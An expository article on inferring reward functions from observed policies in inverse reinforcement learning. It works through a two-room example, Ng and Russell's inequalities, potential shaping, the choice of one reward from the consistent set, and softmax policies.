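# Identifying a reward function from an optimal policy

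## What it means to infer a reward from a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a numerical score for each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts with a record of behaviour and seeks the reward behind it. Typical cases in Kang (2026), *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, include a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer who has logs of expert helicopter pilots and wants a reward that reproduces their flying. The largest real-world application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used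 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Quite different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation usually still can't tell which reward the agent has.

### From a reward to a policy

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which models an agent making repeated choices. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, and collects a reward r(s, a). It then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016)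 uses "environment" to mean an MDP without its reward, so the environment includes the discount factor.

An agent is in a building with two rooms, A and B. It has two actions, "stay" and "move", and both always succeed. The discount factor is 0.5. The agent receives a reward of 0 for each step it spends in A and 1 for each step in B. This is a state-only reward, because it depends on the room and not on the action.

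A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The two rooms allow four policies that never randomise, and the value of each is easy to work out.

| Action in A | Action in B | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0 | 2 |
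| move | stay | 1 | 2 |
| stay | move | 0 | 1 |
| move | move | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent that settles in B collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2. An agent that starts in A and moves gets nothing on the first step and then half of 2. The second policy in the table does at least as well as every other from both rooms, and that makes it the optimal policy. (Randomising between actions wouldn't help.)

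Listing every policy stops being practical once there are more than a few states. The usual method goes through the Q-function, which measures how good a single action is when the agent behaves optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states and V is now the value function of the optimal policy. Since an optimal agent takes the best action available, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over the actions in s. Together these two statements make up the Bellman equation. One can solve it by starting from any guess for V and applying the equation again and again. From a guess of 0 in both rooms, the values for A and B become (0, 1), then (0.5, 1.5), then (0.75, 1.75), and they close in on (1, 2), with the error halving each time from the second round on because γ is one half.

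The Q-values are 0.5 for staying in room A and 1 for leaving it, and 2 for staying in room B and 1.5 for leaving it. The optimal policy picks the action with the larger Q-value in each room, so we can't tell from the policy how large the gaps are.

### Many rewards for one policy

This calculation maps rewards to policies, and many different rewards map to the same policy. A reward for the two-room building is a table of four real numbers, one for each action in each room. There are infinitely many such tables but only four policies that don't randomise. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the optimal action does not vary smoothly with the reward. Raising the reward in B from 1 to 1.3 doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Lowering it gradually changes nothing until it drops below the reward in A, when the agent's choices flip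 in both rooms at once.

The extreme case is a constant reward. If every action in every room gives a reward of 3, then every policy has value 6 from every room. Every policy is therefore optimal, including the agent's, so observing an optimal agent cannot rule out a constant reward.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number α changes its unit and multiplies the value of every policy by α. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the baseline and adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, which is 2c in the two rooms. Neither change affects which policy is optimal. Amin and Singh prove this for every environment on the same set of states, and they treat rewards that differ only in this way as the same incentives written in different units. For example, they consider the reward (1, 2, 3, 4) over four states equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

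There is a catch with added constants, which *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel behaviour, notes: they are harmless only when the agent cannot affect how long the episode lasts. Suppose the agent in the two rooms also has an action "leave", which ends everything after the current step. With the original reward it never leaves, since settling in B is worth 2 and leaving from B is worth 1. Now subtract 2 from both rewards, so that A pays −2 and B pays −1. Settling in B is worth −2, leaving from B is worth −1, and the agent walks out at the first opportunity. (The shift would be harmless again if the agent also paid 2 for every step after it had left.)

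The reward is still ambiguous after its units and baseline are fixed. Cao and colleagues give a simple way to construct a reward that fits any given optimal policy. This reward is positive for the action the agent takes in each state and zero for the others, as in the last row below.

| Reward | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | go to B and stay |
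| Ten times the true reward, plus 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | go to B and stay |
| Constant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | anything |
| Paid for the action | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | go to B and stay |

An agent with the reward in the last row gets 1 per step for choosing "move" in room A or "stay" in room B, and nothing for being in B itself. No change of units turns this reward into the true one, yet an agent with either reward behaves the same way as long as the building doesn't change.

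### The inverse problem with the policy in hand

A longer record of the agent's behaviour helps with only one part of the task, which is finding out the policy. Cao and colleagues describe a simple estimator that divides the number of times the agent takes each action in a state by the number of visits to that state. If the agent keeps returning to every state, these fractions converge to the true policy, and the same kind of counting recovers the transition probabilities. But this condition can fail. An optimal agent that starts in room B never goes to A, so no record of its behaviour, however long, contains a choice made in A.

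In the pure form of the inverse problem, the observer knows the environment and the policy in every state, and asks which rewards could have led to that policy. Every row of the last table is still possible, so the remaining ambiguity doesn't come from a limited sample. Economists often pose a wider problem, in which the agent's discount factor and its beliefs about the transitions may also be unknown. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers treated the reward as obvious, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what the servers believed about the effect of where they aimed.

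To say which rewards could have led to a policy, the observer has to assume how the agent turns rewards into behaviour, and this assumption is called the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines it as a function from rewards to policies and counts the transition probabilities as part of it. Exact optimality is one such model. Another common choice is a softmax policy, under which the agent takes every action with positive probability and better actions more often. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that real people fit neither very well. Errors in the behavioural model are therefore a second problem, in addition to the ambiguity.

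Given a behavioural model, the consistent set, which many papers call the feasible reward set, is the set of all rewards that would produce the observed policy. Under exact optimality, a reward with ties between actions has several optimal policies. Amin and Singh count a reward as consistent when the observed policy is among the optimal ones, so constant rewards are always consistent. A different rule for ties gives a different set. For example, if the observer assumed that the agent tosses a fair coin between equally good actions, an agent that reliably goes to B and stays there could not have a constant reward.

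The consistent set almost always has more than one member, so the reward is almost never uniquely identifiable. It is more useful to ask whether the reward is identifiable up to an equivalence, meaning that all rewards in the consistent set are equivalent in some stated sense. The equivalence can be given as a list of permitted changes, such as adding any constant. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, a behavioural model f determines the reward up to a set T of transformations when f(R₁) = f(R₂) if and only if some transformation in T turns R₁ into R₂. T therefore describes exactly which changes to the reward leave the behaviour the same.

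In the two-room example, what an observer can infer depends on what they know about the reward's form and how the agent chooses. If they know the reward depends only on the state, going to B and staying there is optimal exactly when B's reward is at least as high as A's. Any two non-constant rewards that satisfy this differ only by a positive scale and an added constant, so the reward is identifiable up to those changes. This fails if the reward can also depend on the action. Scaling the reward up doesn't change what an exactly optimal agent does, but it makes a softmax agent with a fixed temperature choose more consistently, so that agent's policy depends on the scale.

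An equivalence can also be so loose that the claim of identifiability is empty. If two rewards count as equivalent whenever they give the same policy in the environment at hand, every reward is identifiable by definition. Under Amin and Singh's much stricter standard, two rewards are equivalent only if they give the same optimal policies in every environment with those states. Some of the ambiguity is then only a difference in representation, which is harmless and which no experiment can remove. The rest comes from observing the agent in too few environments, and Amin and Singh show that observing it in others can reduce this ambiguity, except when the reward is constant. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent to what it does, so it may behave exactly like an agent that cares about room B. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise the indifferent agent would therefore have to misidentify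 the one that cares about room B.

### Why one might need the reward at all

If the aim is to reproduce the agent's behaviour in the same environment, the policy is enough, and one can learn it directly from pairs of states and actions without assuming that the agent is optimising anything. Imitators sometimes infer a reward anyway because it helps them generalise. Skalse and Abate say that the reward then need not match what the demonstrator wanted, so long as the imitation improves. A match is essential when the aim is to understand the agent's preferences.

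Knowing the reward also becomes essential when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues make this point with the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Econometric models of the time summarised how people had behaved in the past. Lucas observed that people's decision rules are their best responses to their circumstances, so a change in government policy will change those rules. A model fitted to the old rules will therefore give misleading predictions exactly when a government wants to use it. Predicting behaviour under the new circumstances requires knowing what people want.

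Suppose someone rewires room A so that the button marked "stay" takes the agent to B and the button marked "move" leaves it in A. A copy of the old policy will keep pressing "move" and remain in A forever. An observer who knows that the agent values being in B can solve the new MDP and correctly predict that it will press "stay". An observer who instead inferred a reward for the action, which fitted the old behaviour perfectly, will wrongly predict that the agent will keep pressing "move".

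Rawat and Rust give a real example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars. The rate has varied so little that researchers can learn almost nothing from the historical record about what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how the car market would settle under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol leaves most citizens better off, raises total revenue from cars and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. A purely descriptive model could have made some forecasts of this kind if Danish tax rates had varied more. Without that variation, the forecast depended on the inferred preferences, and so on the assumptions used to choose them over others that fit the same behaviour.

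### Where the question came from

The question is older than reinforcement learning. In a RAND memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) looked for the criteria that make a given policy optimal under the constraints of the problem, and found ways to solve some simple cases. A year later Kalman asked for all the performance indices that make a given control law optimal. He answered for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic losses, where a stable control law is optimal for some such loss only if it passes a test on its response at every frequency. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two criteria to yield the same control law under fixed dynamics. Economists came to the problem through data. The best-known example is John Rust's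 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin. According to the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1*, Zurcher decided each month whether to keep each bus's engine or pay a large sum to replace it, and Rust estimated the payoffs that best explained his decisions. This line of work is called dynamic discrete choice. Kang proves that its standard model and the softmax model of IRL give the same policy for the same reward, although economists attribute the apparent randomness to influences that the agent sees and the observer doesn't.

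In machine learning the problem dates from Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page conference abstract. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell treated it formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They considered an observer who knows the entire policy and one who has only a finite set of trajectories, and in both cases they named "degeneracy", the large set of rewards that fit the observed behavior, as a key issue. For a finite MDP with a state-only reward, they described the whole set of rewards that fit a known policy with a system of linear inequalities. Their algorithms use a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, looking for one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

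## Finding the rewards that make a policy exactly optimal

An observer who knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, and assumes the policy is exactly optimal, can find the set of reward functions consistent with that policy by solving Ng and Russell's linear inequalities. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) derive these inequalities in full for state-only rewards in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*.

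### The condition for a state-only reward

R is the column vector of rewards, with one entry per state. Each action a has a transition matrix P_a, whose row for state s holds the probabilities of the next states when the agent takes a in s. The policy π also has a transition matrix, P_π, whose row for s matches the row for s in P_a, where a is the action π takes in s.

The value of a state under the policy is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1.

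The policy is optimal exactly when the agent can never gain by taking a different action once and then going back to the policy. For every state s and action a, this means

R(s) + γ(P_πV)(s) ≥ R(s) + γ(P_aV)(s).

The agent collects R(s) whatever it does in s, so R(s) cancels. Dividing by γ and substituting the formula for V leaves Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

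where the inequality has to hold in every row, which means in every state.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + ⋯, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected number of times an agent starting in s will be in s′, with a visit t steps away counting as γᵗ. Multiplying this matrix by the reward vector gives the value of each state under the policy. Multiplying those values by P_π − P_a then gives, for each state, the expected value of the next state under the policy minus its expected value under action a.

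In the two-room example, the policy "move in A, stay in B" always leads to B. An agent that starts in A receives R(A) once and then R(B) at every later step, with discounts that sum to 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, so V(A) = R(A) + R(B). An agent that starts in B receives R(B) at every step, so V(B) = 2R(B). Staying in A or moving from B would put the agent in A instead of B, so both inequalities are V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0, which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A).

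The consistent set is therefore every reward with R(B) ≥ R(A), so the observer learns the direction of the difference but not its size.

In larger environments, the set of consistent rewards is also a cone with flat sides. The inequalities are linear and have no constant term, so any positive multiple of a consistent reward is consistent, and so is the sum of two consistent rewards. There is one inequality for each state and alternative action, so a grid of 256 cells with five actions has 1,024. One short calculation can check a recovered reward against all of them.

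### Rewards that depend on the action

If the reward may depend on the action, the immediate rewards no longer cancel. Let r_π be the column of rewards for the actions that the policy takes, and r_a the column for action a. The condition becomes

r_π − r_a + γ(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹r_π ≥ 0 for every action a.

In the two rooms, this gives two inequalities. Staying in A is no better than moving if r(A, move) + r(B, stay) ≥ 2r(A, stay), and leaving B is no better than staying if 3r(B, stay) ≥ 2r(B, move) + r(A, move).

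Inequalities are convenient for checking a reward but awkward for producing one. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, with an explicit description of the set. In the discounted setting, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) also uses, every consistent reward has the form

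r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − g(s, a).

Here V can be any function of the state. The number g(s, a) is zero for the actions that the agent takes and can be anything from zero upwards for the others. V turns out to be the optimal value function of the resulting reward, and g(s, a) is the gap between the best Q-value in s and the Q-value of a. (The finite-horizon formula in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a plus sign before the sum, which is a slip; *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the correct minus.)

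Choosing a value V for each state and a nonnegative gap g for each action the policy does not take determines a consistent reward table. In the two-room example, two values and two gaps determine the four rewards. Every reward table, consistent or not, corresponds to exactly one choice of V and g. The observer learns from the policy only that no gap is negative.

With this much freedom the observer loses even the direction. Take V(A) = 10, V(B) = 0 and a gap of 0.5 for each action not taken:

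| Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 10 | 0 | −5.5 |

Both actions have higher rewards in A than either has in B, yet an optimal agent leaves A at once and never returns. Leaving immediately gives 10, while staying one more step and then leaving gives 4.5 + 5 = 9.5 after discounting. Returning from B has a reward of −5.5, which outweighs the discounted 5 from leaving A again. So the conclusion that B is at least as good as A required assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

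### Potential shaping

This strange table is the true reward, 0 in A and 1 in B, with an extra term added. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked what one can add to a reward without changing the optimal policy. They let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as on s and a. One can then choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. This is potential shaping, and with Φ(A) = −9 and Φ(B) = 2 it turns the true reward into the table above.

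They were interested in training, where designers often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, which can backfire. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. If the bonus for each step is instead a difference in potential, and there is no discounting, the agent loses on one half of the circle what it gained on the other.

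The proof that shaping is safe takes only a few lines. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, shaping adds this to the discounted sum of rewards:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and each later pair of neighboring brackets cancels in the same way. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. Φ is bounded because there are finitely many states, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows and the total change is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Every policy's value from a state s therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), so an optimal policy remains optimal.

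The argument works for any transition probabilities. It also proves that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is optimal. Shaping shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, so the differences between actions' Q-values don't change.

Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case of shaping in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require Φ to be zero in any terminal state, where an episode ends, so adding a constant is not shaping when there is a terminal state. This fits the earlier example, where subtracting 2 made the agent walk out of the building.

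Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes to the reward that are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result by showing that shaping is still the only addition with this guarantee when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about the transition probabilities.

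The guarantee applies to rewards attached to the step from s to s′, but it can fail if the observer records the shaped reward as a table of states and actions. In the rewired room A, the button marked "stay" leads to B and the one marked "move" leaves the agent in A. If the 10 in the table is a reward for getting from A to B, the agent presses "stay" and goes to B, as it would with the true reward. If the 10 is a reward for pressing "move", the agent presses "move" forever. The earlier reward given for the action is a similar case, because in the original building it equals twice the true reward plus shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2.

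### All the changes that one environment allows

An observer studying one known environment doesn't need a guarantee for all possible dynamics, so the consistent set contains more than shaped and rescaled copies of the true reward. Suppose we add a penalty of 3 to the true reward whenever the agent leaves B. The agent never leaves B, so its behaviour is the same. Shaping and rescaling can't produce this penalty, because shaping doesn't change the gap in value between the two actions in either room, and rescaling multiplies both gaps by the same number. Under the true reward, both gaps are 0.5. The penalty raises the gap in B to 3.5 and leaves the gap in A unchanged.

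The fine does change the ranking of the suboptimal policies. For an agent starting in A, going back and forth forever is worth 2/3 under the true reward and −4/3 with the fine, while staying in A is worth 0 either way.

Skalse and colleagues describe the full range of changes that leave the optimal policies of one environment intact, and call them optimality-preserving transformations. Such a transformation turns R₁ into R₂ if there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every s and a,

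E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. The E stands for the average over next states.

Every state has at least one optimal action, so Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left-hand side over the actions. That makes the condition a Bellman equation for R₂, which has only one solution. Ψ must therefore be the optimal value function of R₂, and the actions that reach equality must be the optimal actions under R₂. By assumption, they are also the optimal actions under R₁. The condition is essentially the explicit formula with Ψ in place of V, except that every suboptimal action now needs a gap strictly above zero.

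Skalse and colleagues call an optimal policy maximally supportive if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. They prove in Theorem 3.2 that such a policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. Knowing the set of all optimal policies would leave the same ambiguity.

The assumption about ties matters because it implies that any action the agent doesn't take is strictly worse than the ones it does. In the two rooms, this means that R(B) is greater than R(A), so constant rewards are ruled out, as they were for the coin-tossing agent. Without the assumption, constant rewards remain possible, and an observer who chose one and computed an optimal policy from it could get "stay in A forever".

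Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises under any tie-breaking rule that sometimes leaves out an optimal action. For any such rule, there are two rewards that produce the same observed policy but have different sets of optimal policies. The observer then can't rely on a recovered reward even to find an optimal policy in the agent's original environment.

Assuming that no other action is as good as the chosen one is demanding, since a real agent may well settle on one of two equally good actions out of habit. The assumption also rules out few rewards, because exact ties occur only on the boundary of the consistent set. For example, a reward of 0 in A and 0.000001 in B is still allowed, even though a tiny numerical error could reverse the optimal policy.

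### States the agent never visits

So far the observer has known the policy in every state. A softmax agent eventually visits every state that can be reached, but recordings of an optimal agent may cover only some of them. Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.6 that the same characterisation holds in this case, except that the new reward needs to have the same optimal actions as the old one only in the visited states, and can make any actions optimal elsewhere.

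If the agent starts in B and stays there, the rewards in A are still partly constrained, because the agent would go to A if A were good enough. Suppose both actions in B give a reward of 1. Staying is worth 2, and leaving is worth 1 plus half the value of A, so the value of A must be below 2. This holds whenever both actions in A give rewards below 1. If staying in A gives a reward of 0.9 and moving gives 0, an agent placed in A would stay there, contrary to the true policy, and recordings of the agent in B could not reveal the difference.

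The limit on A's value also depends on the penalty for moving there. With a penalty of 10 for leaving B, the value of A can be anything below 22, and the reward for staying in A can be almost 11 per step. Someone who uses the recovered reward to plan from a new starting point could therefore make very bad choices about states that the agent avoided.

State-only rewards are much safer here. The agent's decision not to leave B shows that R(B) is greater than R(A), so in this example the observer would learn nothing more from seeing the agent in A.

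### Choosing one reward from the set

Most uses of a reward call for a single one. Ng and Russell wrote their heuristic for choosing it as a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. In the version that Zhu and colleagues present, the programme looks for the state-only reward that maximises

Σₛ minₐ [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where the minimum is over the actions that the policy does not take in s. The reward has to satisfy Ng and Russell's condition, and every entry has to lie between −R_max and R_max.

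The part before the minus sign is the margin. It adds up, over all states, the future value the agent would lose by taking the best alternative action. Constant rewards have a margin of zero, so this part favours rewards with a positive margin where any exist. The bound R_max is necessary because doubling the rewards doubles the margin, so there would otherwise be no maximum. The part with λ penalises the total size of the rewards. This favours sparse solutions, where most states have a reward of exactly zero, on the view that a simple explanation of the behaviour is preferable.

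In the two-room example, the programme maximises 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). With R_max = 1 and any λ below 2, the solution is −1 for A and 1 for B. Once λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the solution is zero for both. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a critical value always exists, and suggest searching for a λ just below it to get the simplest reward that isn't zero. They also allow the user to require non-negative rewards, which changes the solution to 0 for A and 1 for B. This happens to be the true reward. The observer's choice of whether to allow negative rewards therefore determines whether the agent appears to dislike A or merely to get nothing from it.

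Zhu and colleagues tried the programme on a 16-by-16 grid in which the agent moved in a random direction 10 per cent of the time. The programme took 1.65 seconds to run. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a random reward would score around 0. Its optimal policy agreed with the true one in 94 per cent of the states. The other 6 per cent are probably ties between equally good actions, since the constraints ensure that the observed policy is optimal under the recovered reward.

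A reward of zero always satisfies the constraints, so the programme always has an answer, but the answer may be useless, particularly when the agent pursued several conflicting goals in turn. In that case, Zhu and colleagues divide the record where the goal changed and infer a separate reward for each stretch.

The observed behaviour gives no reason to think that the selected reward is the true one, since the agent's actual reward might be spread over many states and have small margins. These rules are easier to defend as useful conventions. Zhu and colleagues point out that most IRL methods solve non-convex problems, where an algorithm can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and that this makes results hard to reproduce. This is a serious drawback in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers may plan further experiments around an inferred reward. The linear programme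 is convex, so any locally best solution is best overall. Two laboratories with the same policy and settings will get the same reward unless several rewards tie for the maximum, and anyone who disagrees with the choice can see which assumptions produced it. A large margin also makes small numerical errors less likely to change the optimal policy.

These advantages are enough if the reward only has to reproduce the policy in the same environment, but they don't ensure that it predicts behavior correctly when the environment changes. Suppose the observer applies the same rule to action-dependent rewards between −1 and 1, measuring the margin in Q-values and keeping λ small. In the two rooms, the rule selects −1 for staying in A, 0 for moving from A, 1 for staying in B and −1 for moving from B. If room A is then rewired as before, pressing "stay" there gives a reward of −1 and leads to B, whose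 value of 2 is discounted by half, for a total of 0. Pressing "move" forever is also worth 0. The selected reward therefore doesn't predict which button the agent will press, whereas an agent with the true reward would press "stay".

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that the choice of reward should depend on its intended use. They show that a reward chosen to suit the application can do better than an arbitrary member of the consistent set, and that the best choice may lie outside the set. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, they propose planning with a centroid, roughly the average of the candidate rewards.

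## Finding the rewards behind a policy that randomises

Suppose the agent in the two rooms moves to B 80 per cent of the time when it is in A, and stays 80 per cent of the time when it is in B. An exactly optimal agent mixes two actions only if they are equally good, so an observer who assumes exact optimality has to conclude that the agent is indifferent between moving and staying, and would conclude the same from a split of 99 to 1. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economic data, where people in the same recorded situation usually make different choices and a model with one best action can't explain why. Economists and machine learning researchers both avoid the problem by assuming a softmax policy.

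### The softmax policy

The most common softmax model gives the agent a bonus for randomising. The bonus depends on the entropy of the policy in the current state,

H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the actions and log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, 0.50 for a split of 80 to 20, and 0.69 for an even split between two actions, which is the most that two actions allow. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) + λH(π(· | s)). The number λ, often called the temperature, is the amount of reward the agent would give up for one unit of entropy.

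From here on, V(s) is the best value the agent can achieve with the bonuses included, and Q(s, a) is r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) as before. Cao and colleagues derive the solution:

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) and π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

The first formula is the ordinary Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by a smooth approximation, which approaches the maximum as λ shrinks to zero. The second formula is the softmax policy.

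With the original reward of 0 in A and 1 in B, the Q-value of ending up in B is 0.5 higher than that of ending up in A, whichever room the agent starts from. The agent therefore chooses B 99 per cent of the time at λ = 0.1, 62 per cent at λ = 1 and 51 per cent at λ = 10.

Economists get the same probabilities from an agent that never randomises on purpose. Before each choice, this agent privately draws a random shock for every action from a Gumbel distribution, which has a long upper tail, and then takes the action with the highest sum of Q-value and shock. It chooses an action with a low Q-value only when that action's shock is large. When the agent chooses an action, that action's shock averages −λ log π(a | s). With λ = 1, that is 1.61 for an action the agent takes 20 per cent of the time and 0.22 for one it takes 80 per cent of the time. The average of the two, weighted by how often the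 agent takes each action, is 0.50, which equals the entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust find the economists' explanation more natural, since it isn't clear why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy, but it's impossible to tell from any record of choices which explanation is right.

### Foreseen and unforeseen randomness

Skalse and colleagues call the policy described so far the maximum-causal-entropy policy. A second model, the Boltzmann-rational policy, instead applies the softmax to the ordinary Q-values, which assume that the agent will act optimally from the next step on, even though its later choices will also be random. Rawat and Rust note that Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, uses this second model and so treats randomness as error.

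Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy agents can behave differently. Suppose both rooms give zero reward, λ is 1, and B has a second "stay" button that works just like the first. A Boltzmann-rational agent in A is indifferent between its two buttons and leaves half the time. A maximum-causal-entropy agent leaves 55 per cent of the time, because B has three buttons to randomise over and A has two. (In the economists' version, the best of three shocks is higher on average than the best of two.) An observer who mistook this second agent for a Boltzmann-rational one would wrongly conclude that its reward is not constant.

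### What the frequencies add

Dividing the softmax probabilities of two actions in the same state cancels V(s). Taking logs then gives

λ log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

Unlike a deterministic policy, a softmax policy shows the size of the gap between two actions' Q-values. At λ = 1, an 80 to 20 split between the actions means a gap of log 4, or 1.39, and a 62 to 38 split means a gap of 0.5. The gap includes differences in both the immediate reward and everything that follows, and the action frequencies aren't enough to separate the two.

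A noisy agent is more informative about its rewards than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when people compare two recorded trajectories and say which is better. Noiseless answers give only the order of the trajectories. If people's error rate rises according to a known formula as two trajectories get closer in value, it also shows how far apart the values are.

The extra information depends entirely on that formula. If the private shocks were normally distributed with the same variance as the Gumbel distribution, an action taken 80 per cent of the time would have a lead of 1.53 instead of 1.39. The observer also needs accurate probabilities, including those of actions the agent rarely takes.

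### Every reward that fits

Taking the log of the softmax policy and writing out Q gives

λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s).

An observer who knew the value function could solve this for the reward. But the policy reveals nothing about the value function, as Cao and colleagues show in their Theorem 1. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. Then exactly one reward makes π the entropy-regularised optimal policy and v its value function:

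r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s).

This formula for the reward is the previous equation rearranged, so there can't be more than one such reward. Substituting it into the formula for Q, with v as the value function, cancels the terms in v(s′) and leaves Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The smooth maximum of these Q-values is v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1, so v solves the smooth Bellman equation.

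The remaining step is to show that v is the equation's only solution. Suppose V is also a solution, and let d be the largest amount by which V exceeds v in any state. Replacing v with V on the right-hand side raises each Q-value, and therefore the smooth maximum, by at most γd. That means d ≤ γd, which is impossible for a positive d because γ is below 1. The same argument with V and v swapped shows that v never exceeds V, so the two are equal and the softmax of the Q-values is π.

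In the formula for exactly optimal policies, the gap g(s, a) was free. Here −λ log π(a | s), which the observer knows, replaces it. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers. The policy fixes n(k − 1) of them, leaving n free, one per state. For the grid of 256 cells with five actions, the 1,024 inequalities become 1,024 equations in 1,280 unknown rewards, leaving 256 free numbers.

### Two rewards behind one policy

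In the two-room example there are four rewards and two free numbers, v(A) and v(B). Take λ = 1 and the agent that chooses B 80 per cent of the time from either room. Two choices of v give these rewards:

| Value function | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 2 | −1.61 | −1.22 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

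With the first reward, the agent seems to care about which button it presses. Neither room is better than the other, but "move" has the higher reward in A and "stay" has the higher reward in B. With the second, the agent seems to like being in B, where both actions have higher rewards than either has in A. Yet both rewards give exactly the same action probabilities, and they would lead to different behaviour only in a different environment.

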